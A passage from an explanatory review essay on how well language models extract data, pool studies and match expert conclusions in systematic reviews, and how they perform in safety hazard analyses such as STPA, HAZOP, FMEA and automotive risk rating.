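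GPT-4.1's accuracy by field ranged from 32% for the authors' academic sub-disciplines to 100% for whether the authors stated their model's purpose. The 100% means little, because the right answer was "yes" for all 536 papers. How the authors evaluated their simulation matters more for judging whether to trust the simulation, and GPT-4.1 scored only 54% on that field, while GPT-5.0 scored 71%.

The human reviewers worked in pairs and agreed on only 74% of answers before a third person settled the differences. If the third person always sided with one of the two, reviewers matched the final answer about 87% of the time on average (74% plus half of the remaining 26%), so GPT-5.0's 82% doesn't show that it did better than a typical reviewer.

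*Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* (Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues, 2025) tested o3 on five trials of a therapy for insomnia. It was 75% accurate overall, and better at extracting text, such as the country or study design, than numbers. On ten psoriasis trials, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84% to 96% when it extracted four items at a time instead of all at once and looked again for any it had reported as missing. An operator could easily use this procedure to extract facts from inspection reports.

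Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies for a Japanese sepsis guideline. Between 82 and 92% of the background entries, such as patient characteristics, were free of errors, compared with 28 to 81% of the outcome data. The standard for background data was lenient, because an entry with about 80% of the information counted as free of errors. Most errors in the outcome data were missing values, while invented values made up 4 to 10%. Over three sessions with the same files, the models gave the same outcome data only 45 to 66% of the time.

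An obvious remedy is to use two models and have a person check where they disagree. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, tried this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. Both models were fully correct in 315 of 384 fields (82%). The abstract says at least one was fully correct in 365 fields (95%), but the detailed results add up to only 339 (88%).

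In 28 fields both models were only partly correct, and their answers almost always matched. A reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have accepted nearly all of these answers. Most were probably harmless, since a mean without its range counted as partly correct, but agreement between two models does not prove that an entry is complete.

Models had the most trouble extracting open-ended facts. In *SciLitBench*, the best open-weight models identified the publication year of 97% of 888 papers, but their labels for a paper's computational approach overlapped with the human labels by only 37%. No model recovered more than 30% of the evaluation results or 25% of the limitations that people had recorded. Some models were precise, with up to 92% of their extracted evaluation results supported, because they extracted little.

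A study's limitations qualify its findings, so an overview built from these extractions would lack most of its qualifiers before summarization began. When Zabaleta and Lin ran Llama 3.3 70B through all the stages, 33 papers reached extraction, and the model extracted every field correctly for only four.

### How one misread number changes the pooled result

The simplest way to pool studies gives more weight to the more precise ones. If yᵢ is the effect that study i found and SEᵢ is its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have shifted the result, then

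pooled effect = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ².

Suppose one study found an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and another found 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2. Their weights are 100 and 25, so the pooled effect is

(100 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.6) / 125 = 0.28.

Now suppose a model misreads the second standard error as 0.05, perhaps from the wrong row of a table. The second weight rises from 25 to 400, and the pooled effect becomes

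(100 × 0.2 + 400 × 0.6) / 500 = 0.52.

One wrong number has nearly doubled the pooled effect, although both study effects are correct. It also makes the result look more certain. The standard error of the pooled effect is 1/√Σwᵢ, so the 95% interval narrows from 0.10–0.46 to 0.43–0.61, which excludes the correct pooled effect. Misreading the second effect as 0.8 instead of 0.6 would have changed the pooled effect much less, to 0.32.

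Many reviews use a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between studies by adding a variance τ² to every SEᵢ². This limits how much weight a single study can get. With τ² = 0.04, the correct data give 0.35 and the misread data 0.42. In practice, reviewers estimate τ² from the same data, so an extraction error can also distort τ².

A program that checks for impossible values would accept 0.05, because it is an ordinary standard error. Someone would have to compare it with the study. The arithmetic is easy to automate without errors, so the accuracy of a meta-analysis depends mostly on which studies and numbers go into it.

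### Systems that carry out most of the review

Giving a model the included studies and asking for a finished review works badly. Zou and colleagues tried this ten times for each of two topics. The drafts misreported sample sizes, effects and confidence intervals, left out important outcomes, and in several cases reported findings that did not exist. Converting the tables and figures into a more readable form beforehand did not help.

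The results sections still scored 68% and 75% on PRISMA, a standard checklist for reporting reviews. An LLM judge gave these scores, and a human reviewer's scores for ten of the drafts were very similar. But the checklist mainly covers whether a draft reports the required items, so a draft can meet the requirement for a confidence interval even if the numbers in it are wrong.

Other groups have therefore built systems that handle the stages separately. The best-known is probably otto-SR, which Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues presented in a 2025 preprint. They report on otto-SR's page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, that it screened with a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for the usual process with two human reviewers. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. In two days it reproduced and updated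 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous medical reviews.

These results are among the best, but also among the hardest to check. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* notes that the tool had not been publicly released as of 2026. Lin and Yeh point out that the evaluation relied on an LLM judge and that the preprint gives no costs. The human baseline also looks low compared with a 2025 study cited by Cinar and colleagues, in which people extracted data with 89% accuracy alone and 91% with a model's help.

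A later abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, aims to validate screening, extraction and bias assessment. This is narrower than the original description of a system that covers everything from search to analysis. Cao also co-authored a broader survey with Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, which found that good results rarely came with verifiable safeguards.

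Lin and Yeh's own system, meta-pipe, has ten stages and stops at five points for a person to make a decision, such as which studies to include. It copies effect estimates into the draft directly from the statistics program's output, so the language model can't misquote them. Lin and Yeh reported no test of the system's accuracy, but they calculated that if each of ten stages were 95% accurate and errors were independent, only 60% of results would get through all ten without an error (0.95¹⁰). They consider this too pessimistic, partly because people correct some errors and the statistical stages don't use a language model.

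*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to go from a question to a pooled estimate without human help. The main test question was whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than other messages, most of them written by people. The run took half an hour and cost about $1.50. The system found 28 records and included eight studies, five of which were among the seven in an expert meta-analysis.

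The experts had found practically no difference between messages written by language models and by humans (0.020 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.048 to 0.093). AutoSynthesis found a small but statistically significant advantage for language models (0.143, 95% interval 0.059 to 0.226), so the two analyses disagree about whether there is a difference. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the gap is below 0.20, a tolerance that earlier research used. By that standard, an advantage of 0.15 for the human-written messages would also have agreed with the experts.

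Part of the gap may be justified, since one of the extra studies appeared after the experts' search. Another measured which messages people preferred instead of which ones persuaded them, and should have been excluded. But that mistake alone does not explain the gap, because leaving out any one study still gave an estimate between 0.13 and 0.16. The system also pooled 20 effects to the experts' 12, and its values for the seven effects that could be matched correlated only moderately with theirs (0.69).

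### Keeping each number with its study, outcome and time

Automated data extraction can copy a number correctly but assign it to the wrong outcome. One trial compared patients who had a clot removed from a brain artery with patients who received only drugs. Its report gave deaths in hospital (42 of 178 patients and 44 of 174) and deaths within 90 days (68 of 177 and 71 of 171). OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, had to report the 90-day deaths but entered the hospital deaths instead. Checking that the numbers appear in the source would not catch this error.

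This error would hardly have changed the comparison, because the ratio of the two death rates is about 0.93 either way. But a reader would have thought that about 24% of the treated patients had died after 90 days, when the true figure was 38%.

The example comes from Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, who designed a system to prevent such mix-ups. It works on pairs of a study and a target. The target specifies five things: the comparison, the population, the outcome, the time point and the conditions of the analysis. Extraction then has several steps:

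1. Gather all the documents about one study, such as the main report, supplements and registry entries, so that two reports on the same patients don't count as two studies.
2. Have the model record each result in the documents together with its comparison, population, outcome and time point.
3. Have the model decide which recorded result, if any, matches the target. If none or several do, it leaves the target unresolved instead of combining figures from different results.
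4. Attach to every number the document, the location and the original text. A program confirms that the passage exists and rejects the result if any number lacks a valid one.
5. Pass the accepted numbers to a statistics program, which calculates and pools the effects.

For the plant, a target could be the restart time of pump B in water below 5 °C this winter. The technician's three tests were done in milder water, so they would not match this target, and its entry in the overview would have to stay open.

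Xie and colleagues divide the work by whether a rule can be written down exactly. A model judges whether a time point matches, while programs do the arithmetic and apply fixed rules. For example, if a study has a high risk of bias in any one of five areas, a program rates the whole study as high-risk. When the model had to apply such rules itself, its overall ratings matched the human ones for 6 of 32 results, compared with 20 when a program applied them.

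Giving the model a calculator is not enough to prevent errors. In another version that lacked the written instructions defining each task, the model called a calculator eight times while grading the certainty of evidence. The calculator's answers were all correct, but the model replaced four with wrong ones in its final output.

In the main test, four systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to work through seven published reviews. Codex and OpenHands are general-purpose agents. The table shows the share of reference facts that each system reported correctly.

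| Stage | Facts | MetaRigor | Codex | OpenHands | meta-pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 869 | 85% | 83% | 78% | 37% |
| Risk of bias | 906 | 57% | 47% | 16% | 27% |
| Certainty of evidence | 114 | 56% | 39% | 38% | 63% |
| Final text | 244 | 92% | 45% | 41% | 71% |
| All | 2,133 | 72% | 61% | 45% | 38% |

MetaRigor got 1,539 of the 2,133 facts right, and 83% of the facts it reported were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 77.01%, compared with 67.23% for Codex. This is the strongest test of a whole workflow among these systems, but it began with extraction. All the systems received the right studies, so errors in search and screening would add to the errors measured here. The comparison also puts meta-pipe at a disadvantage, because Lin and Yeh built it for Claude and had not tested it with other models.

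MetaRigor's lead in extraction is small, and its source check contributed little to it. In a separate test with 195 results, the check rejected ten, four of which were correct. Xie and colleagues note that a valid link does not prove that the passage supports the number.

Changing the model had a larger effect. With GPT-6.1 Terra, MetaRigor delivered 69% of the 195 results correctly, down from 87%, but 93% of the results it delivered were correct, up from 85%. Codex changed in the same direction. For a safety overview, a visibly missing result is usually better than a wrong one, as long as someone fills it in.

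Gaps can still cause errors in later stages if nobody notices them. For one outcome, Codex delivered data from only one of six studies. It then didn't assess the other five for bias, and there was too little data to pool. A list of targets makes such gaps easy to count, but it misses defects that nobody thought to include.

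## Model conclusions compared with those of expert reviewers

A model can have the right studies, copy every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, for example by counting significant results instead of combining the studies' estimates. Suppose three trials of a drug each find an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. Each trial's 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so none of the three effects is statistically significant on its own. Pooling the trials still gives 0.3, but the interval narrows to 0.07 to 0.53, which excludes zero. A model that concluded from the three separate results that the drug does nothing would be wrong.

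Reviewers also have to judge how far to trust the pooled result. Most medical reviewers use GRADE, a system with four levels of certainty. Evidence from randomized trials usually starts at "high". Reviewers lower the level if the studies have a high risk of bias, contradict each other, are too small or address a slightly different question, or if unfavourable studies probably went unpublished. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, gives the wording that suits each level:

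| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | "The drug reduces pain" |
| Moderate | "The drug probably reduces pain" |
| Low | "The drug may reduce pain" |
| Very low | "The evidence on pain is very uncertain" |

"No difference" and "uncertain" are easy to confuse. A narrow interval around zero shows that a drug has little or no effect, while a wide one leaves open whether it helps, harms or does nothing.

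### Models of 2026 and studies that disagree

In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. The abstracts for each question totaled 929 words on average, so the task required little reading and no searching. The table shows how often two of the newer models reached the reference conclusion.

| Relation between the abstracts | Questions | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
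|---|---|---|---|
| They agree or complement each other | 1,440 | 96% | 92% |
| They seem to conflict, but study conditions explain it | 901 | 93% | 93% |
| They conflict, and nothing in them explains it | 780 | 19% | 34% |
| They don't answer the question | 481 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The models got these results when they were also given the right category and a rule for handling it. In the second row, the question also named the relevant condition, such as the cell type, which removes most of the difficulty. When the eight models had to classify the evidence themselves from a broad question, they recognized on average only about half of the conflicts of either kind. They mistook 35% of the unexplained conflicts for explainable ones. Someone who asks for a system overview usually won't know which documents conflict, so this weakness probably matters more than the high scores.

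The rule for unexplained conflicts was to choose the best-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations. In 69% of the wrong answers, the models chose no main conclusion. The category and the rule made the answers follow the required form more often, but raised agreement with the reference by only 0.9 percentage points. The answers also became less consistent, because models that chose a conclusion sometimes took it back under "limitations".

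It is debatable how bad this is. In one question, some rat studies found that a heart hormone stimulates the release of renin, a kidney enzyme, and others found that the hormone inhibits it. The reference answer is inhibition, but a reader with only the abstracts might reasonably hesitate. Gemini matched the reference on 34% of these questions. On about 28% of the questions, or 42% of those it got wrong, it chose a different conclusion that at least one abstract supported. Gemini ran with minimal reasoning and GPT-6.1 Terra with none, so both might do better with more reasoning.

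### MedEvidence

Hedging was not the main problem a year earlier. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, introduced MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The models received the studies behind the review's answer, in full text for 114 of the 329 articles and as abstracts for the rest. They had to choose one of five answers:

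- **Higher** or **lower**, if the reviewers stated a difference, even with a qualification such as "may reduce".
- **No difference**, if the reviewers said there was none.
- **Uncertain effect**, if the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion.
- **Insufficient data**, if no study had enough data for an analysis.

Three annotators wrote the questions. They kept a question only if studies with usable figures made up at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis.

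The 24 models ranged from 7 to 671 billion parameters, where known. DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4% (95% interval 56 to 68%), followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Strict marking lowered the scores somewhat. For example, DeepSeek V3 was marked wrong on one question because it put asterisks around the correct answer, "Lower". Increasing size beyond 70 billion parameters helped little, and medical fine-tuning usually lowered accuracy.

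The models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower", slightly worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data", and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Even the better models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". For one question, the reviewers were uncertain whether daily testing of pupils and staff led to more coronavirus infections than isolation at home, because many staff test results were missing and the interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem. It also considered only infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

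Accuracy rose with the GRADE level of the evidence and with the share of studies that individually supported the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported that answer and 41% of the time when none did. These two figures are partly circular because DeepSeek V3 also determined which answer each study supported, but the other models showed the same trend.

Longer inputs lowered accuracy for smaller models, but not consistently for those with over 100 billion parameters. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts alone than with full articles, by up to 25 percentage points, while the best models usually did better with full articles. In the tests of *ConCise*, shortening the text also helped weaker models and tended to lower the accuracy of stronger ones.

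### A trial that contradicts the review

One question is whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue more than placebo. The only source is a trial in people with Parkinson's disease. In that trial, fatigue fell significantly with the drug, while a smaller fall with placebo was not significant. DeepSeek V3 answered "lower". The reviewers had concluded there was no difference, and none of the 24 models agreed.

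The trial's authors had compared each group with its own starting point, while the reviewers compared the two groups with each other. Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose fatigue falls by 6 points with the drug and 4 with placebo, each with a standard error of 2.5. The first fall is 2.4 standard errors, which is significant, and the second is 1.6, which is not. But the difference between the groups is only 2 points, with a standard error of

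√(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5.

That is 0.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The trial's abstract gives no figures for the placebo group, so a model with only the abstract could not have done this calculation. It could still have detected that nobody had reported the comparison in the question.

A technician's report can mislead in the same way. If vibration fell by a statistically significant amount after an oil change on pump A but not on pump B, a manager who reads a faithful summary of those results might conclude that the new oil suits pump A better, even though the two pumps may have responded almost equally.

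### Telling the model to weigh the evidence

Polzak and colleagues also tried a more demanding prompt that had the model first summarize each article, including the study's design, population and level of evidence, and then answer from these summaries. This helped the five weakest models but lowered the scores of several of the best, and DeepSeek V3's fell by nearly 20%. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence.

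Polzak and colleagues take this as further evidence that models lack scepticism, but the prompt itself had two weaknesses. It added a layer of summarizing, so the final answer no longer came directly from the articles. It also included a table of evidence levels that ranked studies mainly by type, with randomized trials near the top. The coronavirus study was a randomized trial, so the table would have done little to make the model check for missing test results.

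*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) found a more basic problem in earlier summarizers. Their summaries responded too little to the balance of positive and negative inputs and too much to the order of the inputs. The study tested models ranging from small specialized ones to GPT-4 on film reviews and clinical trials, changing the balance of the inputs and checking whether the summary changed with it.

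*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) made a more extreme change by reversing the findings in every abstract. Given the true abstracts of all the studies in a meta-analysis, Gemini Flash 2.5 wrote conclusions that scored 3.16 out of 5 for agreement with the published one. Given the reversed abstracts, it scored 1.01, and the other models did about as badly. A faithful summary of reversed abstracts should be reversed too, though Ha and colleagues call this a vulnerability because the models' conclusions followed false evidence. A model that contradicted a plant's unanimous inspection reports because of its training would be more worrying. The mixed evidence that DeYoung and colleagues used is closer to real archives.

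Models are also poor at stating how strong the evidence is. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 rated the quality of evidence correctly for 39% of questions from systematic reviews. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters on short clinical claims. The models' stated grades were no better than chance, but a simple statistical method could partly predict the true grade from their internal activity. Most of this signal came from the wording of the claims and did not carry over to other topics. The models could hardly do better, because they were given only the claims and none of the studies behind them.

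### Agents that find the studies themselves

In practice, a model often also has to search for the evidence. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews while a filter hid the reviews from them. They split each answer into single facts and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's facts that the review supported with the share of the review's facts that the answer covered. The best of the original eight systems scored 0.337, and the newer gpt-6.1-sol scored 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions, submitted as answers, scored 0.95.

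Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs and found that 18 contained errors in drawing conclusions, such as overstating very uncertain evidence or inventing an effect size. Only six contained errors in finding or choosing sources, which suggests that a better search alone would not close the gap.

Gumus let agents find the finished reviews, so the task was to find and report an expert conclusion. Four open-weight agents answered 65 questions from reviews published between July and October 2026. When the agent had read the review, 2.3% of answers failed, compared with 29.8% when it never retrieved it. But even when the agent had the review, 18% of answers worded the finding too strongly. Some agents correctly wrote that the certainty was low and then stated flatly that a treatment "makes little or no difference". Models inflated certainty in the same way in the rewriting experiments,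 but in this task the right wording depends on a known GRADE level.

When Gumus hid the reviews, failed answers more often understated the certainty. These results are preliminary because language models graded the answers using criteria that no physician had yet approved.

### When the experts are wrong or out of date

A published review can be wrong. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models matched the bias ratings in Cochrane reviews 65% of the time on average over six categories, but matched those of a second group of human reviewers 74% of the time, so the two human groups must have disagreed on some ratings. According to *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, agreement between human reviewers reaches about 80% at best and is much lower for some pairs.

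Experts also seem to disagree most on the questions that models answer worst. Zhang and colleagues asked two reviewers to confirm the proposed category and answer for 5,000 questions, then filtered the results with a language model. About 96% of the questions with compatible abstracts passed, but only 52% of those with unexplained conflicts did. Some questions may have been rejected only because they were in the wrong category. Still, a low model score on the remaining conflicts would be more informative if a third expert had also answered those questions.

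Reviews also go out of date. For 29 of the questions Gumus used, an earlier version of the review had a conclusion that could be compared with the newer one, and in 11 of these the conclusion had changed. Jung and colleagues cite compatible research, in which most Cochrane conclusions stayed the same over time.

One MedEvidence question is whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. The 2015 review concluded that there is no difference, so DeepSeek V3's answer, "uncertain effect", was marked wrong. The model gave that answer because one of the three trials had found a benefit in some of its analyses. This reason was weak by the usual standards for trials, but the uncertainty was reasonable in hindsight, because two further trials in 2017, CLOSE and REDUCE, found fewer strokes with closure.

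This objection explains only some of the disagreement. Models in MedEvidence worked from the same studies as the reviewers, so newer evidence can't account for their different answers. In the methylphenidate and coronavirus questions, the reviewers had specific reasons that the model missed. In a question about a cholera vaccine, DeepSeek V3 compared two doses with three, although the question asked for a comparison with placebo. No second team of experts answered the same questions, so we don't know how far above 62% a careful person would score.

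### Rules for using AI in reviews

Around the start of November 2025, four organizations that publish reviews issued a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). They were Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. They allow reviewers to use AI under these conditions:

- The reviewers remain responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI.
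- They can show that AI does not compromise the review's rigour or integrity.
- People oversee the AI's work.
- The review reports every use of AI that makes or suggests judgements.

A model that proposes a GRADE level would fall under the last condition. JBI's *Global evidence leaders mandate responsible AI use* adds that reviewers must justify each tool for their specific purpose. A good result in screening would therefore not justify using the same model to write the conclusions.

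The statement also supports RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use for everyone involved in reviews, including the developers of AI tools. It recommends that developers publish clear information about their products. According to slides from the National Academies, the first version appeared in September 2024 and a second, in three papers, in summer 2025. The RAISE team had revised the second version twice by the time of the slides. According to the agenda for National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), a webinar in April 2026 was about the updated guidance. Griffith University's *Responsible use of generative AI in systematic reviews* (2026) still includes the basic rule that researchers are responsible and accountable for their work.

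The rules don't specify how much testing is enough. The slides include the question of what counts as "acceptable validation" of an AI tool, and the statement's key messages set no minimum accuracy.

Strict rules also slow reviews down, which leaves doctors with old conclusions. Polzak and colleagues note that the average review takes more than a year, and according to Jung and colleagues, Cochrane re-examines the literature only every two years. Agents can make the delay worse by repeating old reviews. In one of Gumus's tests, an agent relied on a review from 2020, although that review's record pointed to newer ones. The agent called the certainty low, but the latest review rates it as high.

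As a compromise, a model could search for new studies every month and flag reviews whose conclusions might have changed, and experts could decide whether they have. Cochrane already combines automation with checks by volunteers to find relevant studies and plans to use this for more of its reviews. A false alarm would take up some of an expert's time. If the model missed a study, the old conclusion would stay in place until the next scheduled update, as it does now, provided that nobody cancels that update because the model found nothing. Similarly, a plant operator could have a model flag sentences in an overview that a new repair note may have made out of date, and an engineer could decide whether to change them.

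## Model-assisted hazard analysis compared with expert analysis and known faults

Hazard analysts have to work out what could go wrong before it happens, whereas medical reviewers draw conclusions from completed studies. Nobody has a complete list of the right answers for a hazard analysis, so researchers compare a model's analysis with an expert's analysis of the same system, or test the model on faults that developers have found and fixed.

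### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control each other. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss under the worst conditions.
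2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of which controller sends which commands and what feedback it receives.
3. For every control action, list the situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out loss scenarios, meaning the causes that could lead to each unsafe control action or hazard.

For an aircraft's automatic brake controller, one hazard is that the aircraft leaves the runway. The command to brake can contribute to this in four ways:

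| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking during an emergency landing |
| The controller gives it | Braking during the take-off run |
| Wrong time or order | Braking too late after the crew aborts a take-off |
| Wrong duration | Braking stops too early during landing |

A loss scenario for late braking might be that the controller waits for the wheels to spin while they are sliding on a wet runway. The sensor, software and brakes could all be working as specified, so checking each part for faults would not reveal this interaction hazard. STPA therefore examines commands and feedback. In STPA's terms, Mars Polar Lander's software most likely gave the engine shutdown command too early.

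In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and a related method to a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions or people misreading the system's state, rather than broken parts.

The method produces long lists. Raeisdanaei and colleagues estimate that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions (20 × 4) and 320 loss scenarios (80 × 4). By their own count, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at 16 per action, although they call the growth exponential. A plant with 300 control actions would still have up to 4,800 scenarios, which is a lot of work.

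### Correctness of the hazards that models propose

The first studies used ChatGPT. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites one by Diemert and Weber in which 64% of the responses contained useful information. Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarize the same study's result as less than half correct. Both summaries may be accurate, because a response can contain useful information and still have errors. Siddique also cites a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions needed correction. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, applied ChatGPT to an emergency brake and an electricity system, and found the results unreliable without human intervention, according to Raeisdanaei and colleagues. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses that both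 ChatGPT and Gemini carried out alone.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o more information: the control diagram of an aircraft's braking system, lists of losses and hazards, and worked examples. GPT-4o proposed 50 unsafe control actions, including the four in the table above, and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 78% of the unsafe control actions as correct and useful, 12% as correct but useless, and 10% as incorrect. They rated 98% of the loss scenarios as correct and useful.

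The 98% is hard to take seriously. The list of hazards included some from other systems, such as a satellite communication error that prevents the collection of scientific data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. The raters accepted all 22, although the study defined an item as incorrect if it was not relevant to the system. Each of the five scenarios printed in the paper also describes a failure or error in one part, but a major reason to use STPA is to find dangers that arise without any such failure or error.

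The raters also saw only the hazards the model proposed, so the study can't show how many others the model missed. The braking system comes from the public STPA handbook, which GPT-4o may have seen in training.

In a smaller task, GPT-4o decided which hazards could lead to which losses. It found every link in the handbook's examples and also proposed links that the handbook did not contain. At least one of these, between exposing a non-patient to radiation and injuring a non-patient, should have been in the handbook, so models can correct experts on details.

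### HAZOP and failure-mode analysis

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a common method in chemical plants. A team goes through the pipes and vessels, asks how each flow, pressure or temperature could deviate from the design, and records causes, consequences and safeguards.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared an expert worksheet with worksheets that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini each produced from the same piping diagram. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the experts', but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most 13 would be valid at those rates. Similarity scores also failed to detect when hedges had been lost from clinical documents, so an operator shouldn't use these scores to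 approve a safety document.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) describe a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Because few industrial worksheets are available for comparison, they compared workflows and asked experts for their assessment. If the rates from Lee and colleagues applied, 38 to 74 of the 200 rows would be valid, and somebody would have to pick them out.

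Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part or step can fail. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank the risks. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, applied FMEA to a radiotherapy planning system. An earlier expert analysis had listed 290 possible failures. The team used four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for more, sometimes adding user guides to the prompt.

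The models proposed 190 failures. The team rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. Most were minor, with an average risk score of 36, and only three exceeded the team's threshold of 125. All three concerned unclear responsibility, such as everyone assuming somebody else had checked the plan. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but said they already had safeguards.

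The highest-scoring failure, a skipped quality check (8 × 5 × 9 = 360), closely resembles one in the earlier analysis. Nair and colleagues count it as new because the cause is confusion over roles instead of excessive trust in automation. The models broadened the search, but the team removed failures experts already knew about, so the study can't show how many of the original 290 failures the models would have missed.

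The models also ranked the failures poorly. They gave the 79 failures an average risk score of 110, three times the experts' average, mainly because they judged the failures more severe and harder to detect. A manager relying on these scores could easily spend time on the wrong risks.

### Risk ratings for cars

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) makes the largest comparison with experts, using 3,000 cases from industrial car projects. Each case describes a situation in which a car accelerates without a command. Under the ISO 26262 standard, engineers describe the resulting danger and rate how often people encounter the situation, how severe the harm would be and how well people could avoid it. A fixed table converts these ratings into a risk class. The lowest class, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and classes A to D require increasingly strict safety measures.

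Nine models, including GPT-5.5, received structured descriptions of 1,000 test cases and three worked examples for each. They identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but no model scored above 0.2 out of 1 for matching the experts' account of how the hazardous event unfolds. Wu and colleagues call the models' descriptions plausible, but the low scores suggest they were too general.

In one example, the expert wrote that the car was driving downhill and hit a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model omitted the distance and described the road as straight. The printed scenario includes the distance but doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks partly for omitting a fact it was never given.

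The models did worse on risk classes. The best score was 0.261, on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. A few simple rules, such as treating every case with a pedestrian or cyclist as severe, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of class A to C cases that they wrongly rated QM from 14.9% to 41.0% across all nine models. The same instruction raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 24% to 53%, the highest in the test, probably because QM is by far the most common correct answer. An operator who chose a model by accuracy alone could therefore choose one that misses many of the serious risks.

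### Missed components and an analysis of the tool itself

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, ten of them on STPA. Recurring problems included missed rare hazards, duplicates, generic entries and weak countermeasures. Many of the tests used small or public examples.

In STPA, if a model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the analysis will also lack that controller's unsafe actions and loss scenarios. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 find control components, such as sensors and actuators, in 100 patents. One query found 65.6% of them, and combining the answers to four differently worded queries raised this to 92.1%.

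If every query had the same independent chance of finding each component, four queries together would find 1 − 0.344⁴ = 98.6%. Some components must therefore be hard to find whichever query is used. Combining the answers also added wrong components, so Chen and Fleming had the model check each candidate in separate calls and kept those that won a majority vote.

Tetteh and colleagues use a program to prevent another kind of omission. For every control action in the control structure, the program creates four slots, one for each way the action can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The model still writes the control structure, so it can leave out a controller. With identical instructions, the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. No safety engineers rated the results, so we don't know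 how many of the additional unsafe control actions were useful.

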